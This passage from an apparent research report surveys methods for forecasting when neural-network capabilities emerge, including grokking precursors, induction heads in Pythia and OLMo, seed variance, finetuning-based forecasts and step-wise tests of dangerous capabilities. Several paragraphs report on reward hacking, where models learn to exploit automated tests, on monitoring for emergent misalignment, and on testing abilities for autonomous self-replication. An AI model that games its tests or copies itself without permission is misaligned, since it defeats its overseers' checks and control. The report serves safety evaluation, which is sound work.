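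Calibration didn't transfer between tasks either, as thresholds fitted to arithmetic failed on handwritten digits and vice versa. Knowing the mechanism helped. Howe combined the simpler probe with a range of weight norms in which earlier experiments had shown that grokking could happen. Under the changed training, this combination gave a median lead of 12,400 steps and missed no jumps.

On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate to 5%. The blocked runs, which never gained the capability, had learned much of the right structure and showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before their jump. Such runs make forecasting difficult for any method that treats a partly formed circuit as a warning of a jump, because a network can build most of the circuit without ever gaining the capability.

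The most impressive early result also failed a confirmation test. A spectral probe that needed no correct answers had given a lead of 34,200 steps, but in the test it gave false alarms on new blocked runs and turned out to detect mostly the experimenters' interventions rather than the approach of generalisation.

### Checkpoints that others trained

Howe tested public checkpoints of three families of language models to see whether the order holds outside artificial languages. Previous-token heads appeared before copying in all of them. The table shows the checkpoint in each family where this order is clearest. Copying counts as present when repetition lowers the loss by at least 2, and the alarm threshold is again a previous-token score of 0.10.

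| Family | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Reduction in loss from repetition | Copying present by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

This is good evidence that the order is general, but it can't be used to test the forecasts. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the alarm comes at .843 of the time to emergence. For example, OLMo-2 could have learned to copy at any point between 1 and 21 billion tokens. In all five sets of Pythia checkpoints, the jump appears at the same public checkpoint, as we would expect if batch and context size largely determine its timing, so there is no visible variation for a precursor to predict.

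The smallest Pythia model later lost part of the ability, with its induction score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A forecast of when a capability will emerge therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

### Other early-warning signals

Researchers first tried to predict whether grokking would happen, rather than when. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, found that certain slow oscillations in the loss during the first few passes through the data predicted that grokking would occur much later in training. Researchers can use this signal to avoid long runs in which the network will never generalise.

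*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) proposes spectral warning signs of transitions and tests them in four settings. Howe points out that it reports no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler signals. Howe's own spectral probe failed, which shows why these matter, but it used a different measurement, so its failure doesn't show that Hennick and Corlouer's warning signs would fail.

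*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measured the ratio of the distance between a network's internal representations of different answers to the spread among examples with the same answer. A rise to 2.5 times the ratio's value at step 3,000 counted as an alarm. Over eight seeds of modular multiplication, the alarm came an average of 950 steps before generalisation, while the weight norm changed only afterwards. The rank correlation between alarm and generalisation times in Golwala's table is about .89.

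In these eight runs, the alarm came at 76% to 91% of the time to generalisation, similar to Howe's figure for copying. But it came at 68% for modular division and at only 27% for combining permutations. A proportion measured on one task can be badly wrong on another, even with the same signal. Golwala scored the signal by its lead time and did not include a false-alarm rate.

A long lead can also mean that the warning contains little information about timing. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the result of two training updates depended on their order. This measure rose before generalisation in nearly every run that generalised, sometimes with more than 95% of the wait remaining. But on a task about nested brackets, the warning came at step 200 in three runs with the same settings, which generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

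Xu also reports that the lead grows slightly faster than the time to generalisation, as a power law with an exponent of 1.18 on a task that translates commands into actions. An alarm with no timing information would produce nearly the same law. If it always came at step 1,000, the lead would be 700 steps in a run that generalised at step 1,700 and 114,000 steps in one that generalised at step 115,000, which gives an exponent of about 1.2. In Xu's experiments, suppressing the measure delayed or prevented grokking, which suggests that it is related to the cause of generalisation. The measure seems to indicate that a network can generalise, but not when it will.

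Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) reported both false alarms and lead times in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked the probabilities a network gave to correct answers, fitted a linear rule to how these changed, and raised an alarm when the rule fitted badly for two periods in a row. The alarm caught four of five grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in six of twelve runs that didn't grok, so six of its ten alarms were false. A more sensitive threshold caught all five grokking runs but raised false alarms in eleven of the twelve others. The original threshold caught no grokking runs on another set of seeds.

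A monitor can be very accurate and still give little advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied models that began to misbehave broadly after further training on narrow harmful data. Its monitor, which used the models' internal activity, missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. But in 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the misbehaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four. Like the loss threshold for copying, it mainly detected a change that was already under way. Transfer was a problem here too, as one version missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger model until the researchers recalibrated it, and 16.4% of them afterwards.

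Two groups have tried to forecast reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on an automated test without doing the intended task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looked for a precursor in models learning to write code. Before cheating became common, the models improved first at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the test would accept it, and then at reasoning about how to exploit the test. Scores for these abilities predicted later cheating even while cheating was still rare. The abilities made cheating possible, but whether the models cheated depended on the reward. When the researchers switched to a reward for actually solving the tasks, cheating subsided while the scores stayed high.

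*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts the timing of a jump without using an internal precursor. It fits a simulator to ten training runs of a small model, then forecasts when cheating will reach half of all attempts in a larger model under eight new training plans. The simulator's forecast of the median time for a plan was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of each plan. Like the equation for induction heads, the simulator gives a forecast before training begins. It also gives a spread of likely times, but it can't update its forecast during a run.

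### What a forecaster needs to know first

Howe's method requires researchers to decide which capability to test, and what score counts as success, before the capability exists. So it can't show that a model is about to gain an ability nobody thought to look for.

Forecasting the timing also requires a known precursor. Researchers had worked out the circuit for copying years earlier, but nobody has identified the parts behind most capabilities that worry safety researchers. The trap language shows that even the right part can lead to a false forecast when it has another use, so the forecaster needs to know enough about the circuit to choose a second signal that rules this out.

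Finally, the forecasts came from two-layer models small enough to train many times. A developer of a very large model usually has one run, with no earlier seeds to calibrate the interval and no blocked runs to measure false alarms. Howe suggests training blocked runs, either by removing the data the capability needs or by changing the architecture so that the capability can't form. This is possible in principle at any scale, but it requires knowing what the capability needs, which is still unknown for most capabilities.

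## How far do forecasts reach across random seeds and larger models?

Forecasts don't yet extend far across random seeds or to much larger models. Changing only the random seed can affect whether a model gains a capability at all, so a forecast for one large run has to give probabilities. Across model sizes, the best-tested method for capabilities that current models lack has located jumps at about two to four times the compute of the models available. Scores on the parts of a complex task can give an earlier warning, but the same scores can imply very different chances of completing the whole task, depending on how often the parts fail together.

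### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that mostly failed. Making the models larger raised the share of runs that succeeded.

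An imaginary example shows how this can produce a jump between model sizes. Suppose that successful runs score 80%, the others score zero, and the share of successes rises steadily:

| Model size | Seeds that succeed | Average score | Score of most seeds | Chance that the first success comes here, with one run per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 8% | 0% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 24% | 0% | 27% |
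| Third | 60% | 48% | 80% | 38% |
| Largest | 90% | 72% | 80% | 23% |

The average score rises gradually, but each model scores either zero or 80%. A developer who trains one model per size will almost certainly see a jump, at a size that depends partly on luck.

Across seeds in the addition experiment, highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but they became the majority only at larger sizes. Someone who tested one seed per size would therefore probably overestimate the size of the smallest model that can learn the task. Runs still split into a highly successful group and a less successful one when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with the loss on the worst token of each answer, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create the split.

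To test larger language models, researchers reset the top attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random weights, then continued training on different mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most of the models with 500 million weights scored near zero. With 10% exam questions, the models split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. Models with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached that score with only 10% exam questions.

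The runs split mainly on whether the model answered in the required format, which is a modest ability. All the runs started with the same pretrained weights in their other layers. The experiment shows that chance can determine whether a model relearns something, but full training runs could vary more or less than these did.

Larger models aren't always more likely to succeed. On a counting task, average accuracy fell as models grew over some range of sizes because fewer seeds succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving. On a task about turning statements into questions, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored zero. The six-layer models had learned a consistent rule, but the ones that scored zero had learned the wrong rule.

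### The same ability in ten runs

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, while Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when the ability arrives. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model received a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing number.

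Some of the smaller models never learned the task in 143,000 steps, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the step at which they learned it varied widely across seeds. Ten successes in ten runs are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

This result comes from different tests than those in section 9, where induction appeared at the same public checkpoint in every set of Pythia models examined, so the two findings need not conflict. Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to complete a repeated word emerged early, even in smaller models, while the number string took longer. The timing also varied between prompts for the same task. A forecast therefore has to specify the exact test, because different tests of "copying" can show it emerging at different points in the same run.

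To find what had changed at the jump, they took the last checkpoint before a model succeeded and the first one after, and ran both on the same prompt. They then replaced the earlier checkpoint's attention weights with those the later one had computed, one head at a time, and changed nothing else. Patching the 16 most helpful heads together gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's ability. In their example from the number task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another copied.

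So the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed except the right attention patterns. This agrees with Gopalani and Hu's finding in section 5 that attention was the bottleneck. The result may look stronger than it is, because the researchers chose the 16 heads using the same prompt they tested them on. Sets of heads chosen on different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average in the 410-million-weight models, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. The method also needs the later checkpoint, so it can explain a jump but not forecast one.

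Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn sooner because they have more attention heads, each of which can find the right pattern independently. In the simplest version, every head has the same small chance of finding the pattern at each step. If the average wait is 100,000 steps, 76% of runs succeed within 143,000. With four times as many heads, the average wait falls to 25,000 steps, and 99.7% of runs succeed within the same 143,000. Some of the small models that failed might therefore have succeeded with more training. The real process is probably less random than this. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* rejects the idea that each step is a coin flip and attributes much of the variation to the starting weights.

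Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests is much steadier across seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of the same five sizes, and found it generally consistent. Only two runs stood out, both of models with 410 million weights, and both had sudden spikes in training loss.

The individual answers agreed much less. From about step 10,000, agreement between seeds was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. If two models would give the same answer 25% of the time by chance, this means they agreed on about 62% of questions. Some of the disagreement must come from guessing on questions that neither model can answer. Still, a forecaster can predict a benchmark average well and remain unsure which abilities the next run will have.

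### A probability over dates

A single large run is one draw from the distribution of outcomes across random seeds. A forecast for it might give a 20% chance that the capability appears by step 40,000, a 50% chance that it appears by step 70,000, and a 25% chance that it never appears. A forecast that gave only a single step would leave out that last possibility. If six of ten smaller runs gained the capability, at step 60,000 on average, and the other four never did, that average describes only the six that succeeded.

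Leaving out runs that have not yet succeeded also makes the estimated dates too early. *The Kinetics of Training* checked this by doubling the length of experiments that had such runs. Medians calculated only from the successful runs had been 15% to 19% too low, while a method that counted the others as not yet successful predicted the new medians correctly.

Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the probability that a run succeeds separately from how well a successful run performs. Once training has begun, a precursor such as the one Howe tested can narrow the estimate of when a jump will occur.

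*The Kinetics of Training* treats the formation of a circuit as a chance event, but argues that a precursor can still predict when it will happen. It presents its induction forecasts as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues. It predicts when induction will form from the model's own previous-token attention, using a ratio of 1.241 fixed on five Pythia models. The ratio was 1.244 for OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture and training data. Forecasts that used 200 randomly chosen heads instead had a typical error of 42.5%, no better than guessing.

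These results are compatible, because a date can be unpredictable before training and predictable once part of the circuit has formed. The forecasts covered a narrow range of models. Of the six held-out models, five were Pythia models trained on a version of the same text with duplicates removed, and only one was outside the range of sizes used to set the ratio. These tests don't show that the ratio would hold for other capabilities or for much larger models.

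A single training run can't show whether a 70% forecast was well calibrated, because the capability either appears or doesn't. Researchers would need to make many such forecasts, for different capabilities and models, and check whether about 70% come true.

### Finetuning a small model to forecast a larger one

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, the scores show no trend to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by finetuning weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task. The jump then came at a lower level of general ability, and finetuning on more examples lowered that level further.

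They measured general ability by the loss $L$ on ordinary text, and assumed that accuracy stays flat until the loss falls to a point $E$, then rises in a straight line. After finetuning on $D$ examples, the jump comes at

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. To forecast the jump without finetuning, they reduced $D$ to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

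They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights, then compared its forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which the jump occurred. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method still worked:

| Task | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
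| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 can be large in practice. Snell and colleagues estimate that lowering LLaMA 2's loss by 0.15 would require increasing the model from 70 billion weights to about 325 billion. They also compared different formulas on the same four tasks, so the tests were not blind. On GSM8K, one forecast failed although another that used less information succeeded, which they attribute to noise.

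They also forecast a jump on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, but couldn't check it. The largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of the problems, and they predicted that the jump would come at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. That range reflects uncertainty in fitting the curve, but not the differences between seeds that Zhao and colleagues later found. If the ability appears in only some models of that size, a forecast that is right for the typical run could still be wrong for a particular one.

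Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning moves the jump. It may speed up a change inside the model, or reveal an ability that is already there. If a few hundred examples are enough, most of the necessary parts were probably already in place. Snell and colleagues warn that finetuning may work less well for agents that must combine many different skills. They also note that developers have predicted the performance of models trained with up to 1,000 times more compute, but only on tasks where existing models did better than chance.

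### Partial progress on expert solutions

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for progress in models that still fail at a task. They give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most. These measures improved smoothly during training. Forecasts of accuracy based on them, over an 18-fold increase in compute, had about half the error of existing methods.

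Similar measures also ranked 18 reasoning models on tasks left out of the fitting, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on general text. This makes them useful for finding which models are close to an ability. But the model always sees the expert's earlier steps before it predicts the next one, so it could predict the tenth step well and still go wrong at the second when working alone.

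### Predicting a threshold from the data

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* starts from the structure of the training data instead of smaller models. It uses an artificial language in which things of the same class can have the same properties. Suppose a model has read that a man walks, a lawyer walks, and a man is tall. It could infer that a lawyer can be tall too, because a chain of known pairs connects "lawyer" to "tall".

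When the model has seen few pairs, they form small separate groups. As it sees more, the groups suddenly join into one large network, a change that physicists call percolation. With $|E|$ things and $|K|$ properties, this happens after about

$$\sqrt{|E|\,|K|}$$

pairs. For 90 things and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of 162,000 possible pairs.

The researchers used the formula to predict how the timing of a jump changes with the number of properties, $|K|$, rather than exactly when the jump occurs. They predicted that quadrupling the number of properties would double the time before the jump in learning which properties fit which things, and the results matched. The time before the model could unscramble sentences about these properties was instead proportional to $|K|^{1.5}$, so quadrupling the number of properties made it eight times as long. The paper does not explain this exponent.

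To apply the theory to a real language model, we would need to know which facts are connected in its training text and which connections a capability needs, and nobody knows this for most capabilities.

The mix of training data can matter more than the amount. *The Kinetics of Training* describes small Pythia models trained further on text mixed with repeated passages. Copying never emerged when these passages made up 20% of the mix, even with eight times as many tokens, but it always emerged at 35% and above. A forecast based only on compute could therefore fail if a developer changes the data for the next model.

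### Testing a dangerous capability in parts

Many dangerous capabilities require completing a series of steps. RepliBench (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, separately tests the abilities an AI system would need for autonomous replication, which means copying itself to other computers without help. The institute's cyber ranges test a whole series of steps together by having an agent work through a simulated computer network from beginning to end.

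Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent passes each with probability $p$, and one failure ends the attempt. The agent then completes the task with probability $p^{20}$. The same multiplication produced artificial jumps in section 6, but here we care whether the agent finishes the whole task.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.08% |
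| 80% | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 7.9 | 12% |
| 97% | 14.8 | 54% |

Evaluators should record the number of steps completed, because it rises well before full success becomes common. Longer tasks require higher reliability at each step. An agent needs to pass each step 87% of the time to have an even chance of completing a five-step task, and about 98% of the time for a 40-step task.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the agent can't retry. Changing any of these assumptions can have a very large effect. In each case below, the average score on a single attempt at a step is 70%:

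| How the 20 steps behave | Chance of completing them all |
|---|---|
| Ten steps always succeed and ten succeed 40% of the time | 0.01% |
| Every step succeeds 70% of the time, independently | 0.08% |
| In half of the runs every step succeeds 99% of the time, and in the other half 41% | 41% |
| Every step succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent can try each one three times | 58% |

An average can therefore hide both a bottleneck and a serious risk. Evaluators need the score for each step, the number of retries the real task would allow, and a measure of whether the same attempts fail at several steps. The split between seeds is one reason to expect that they do, because a model that lacks an ability may fail every step that uses it.

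Even good step scores can overestimate how well an agent will do on a long task. A separate test of one step usually starts from a clean state, but in a long task the agent has to work with the results of its own earlier decisions and notice which step comes next. The scores can also underestimate performance if the agent finds a route that avoids a step the evaluators thought was necessary.

### Did the parts give warning of the whole?

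A model trained on an artificial language learned grammar after about 100 steps and learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together after about 1,000. Soon afterwards it became much better at unscrambling sentences that needed only those two abilities. For sentences about descriptive properties, increasing the number of properties delayed both the knowledge needed for unscrambling and the unscrambling itself, but it delayed the unscrambling much more. A forecast based on the gap measured with few properties would therefore have predicted unscrambling too early when there were many.

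The gap between induction and a later ability can also depend on model size. *The Kinetics of Training* tested whether Pythia models could learn new labels from examples in the prompt, an ability that came well after induction. It appeared near step 3,900 in models with 410 million and 1 billion weights and near step 12,400 in one with 160 million, while a model with 70 million never learned it.

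Another of its experiments suggests that forecasters should count the parts still missing rather than the total number of parts. Small transformers learned tasks with three, four or five parts, after earlier training had supplied all but three parts of each task. The median waits were 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps respectively, so they did not rise steadily with the number of parts. The uncertainty is large, since all three intervals include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps. The tasks were also parities, in which having only some of the parts does not help at all.

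Forecasts of dangerous capabilities need a similar test. Evaluators would have to score the parts and the whole task on several successive models, and publish a rule for combining the part scores before any model completes the task. If they choose the rule afterwards, they can make almost any set of part scores look like a warning. They should also test whether the rule forecasts better than a count of the steps completed on the full task, which requires no theory about how the parts combine.

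### What outside forecasters lack

Outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's finished model lack the access that most of the methods above require. Snell and colleagues used a series of checkpoints from a training run, knew the loss at each one, and could finetune them. Patel and colleagues needed the probabilities a model gave to each token.

Repeated runs are even scarcer. The 50 PolyPythias runs come with about 7,000 public checkpoints, but the largest models have only 410 million weights because the researchers couldn't afford to train larger ones. They mention a group that trained ten 7-billion-weight models from different seeds but hasn't released the checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues consider it too expensive to train larger models from many seeds. Successive commercial models don't replace repeated runs because they usually differ in size, data and training method at once.

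Most capabilities of concern also have no known precursor (section 9). Where a precursor is known, a developer could measure it at each checkpoint and share the scores without releasing the weights. Before the run ends, outsiders could use those scores to publish dated probabilities that the capability will appear.
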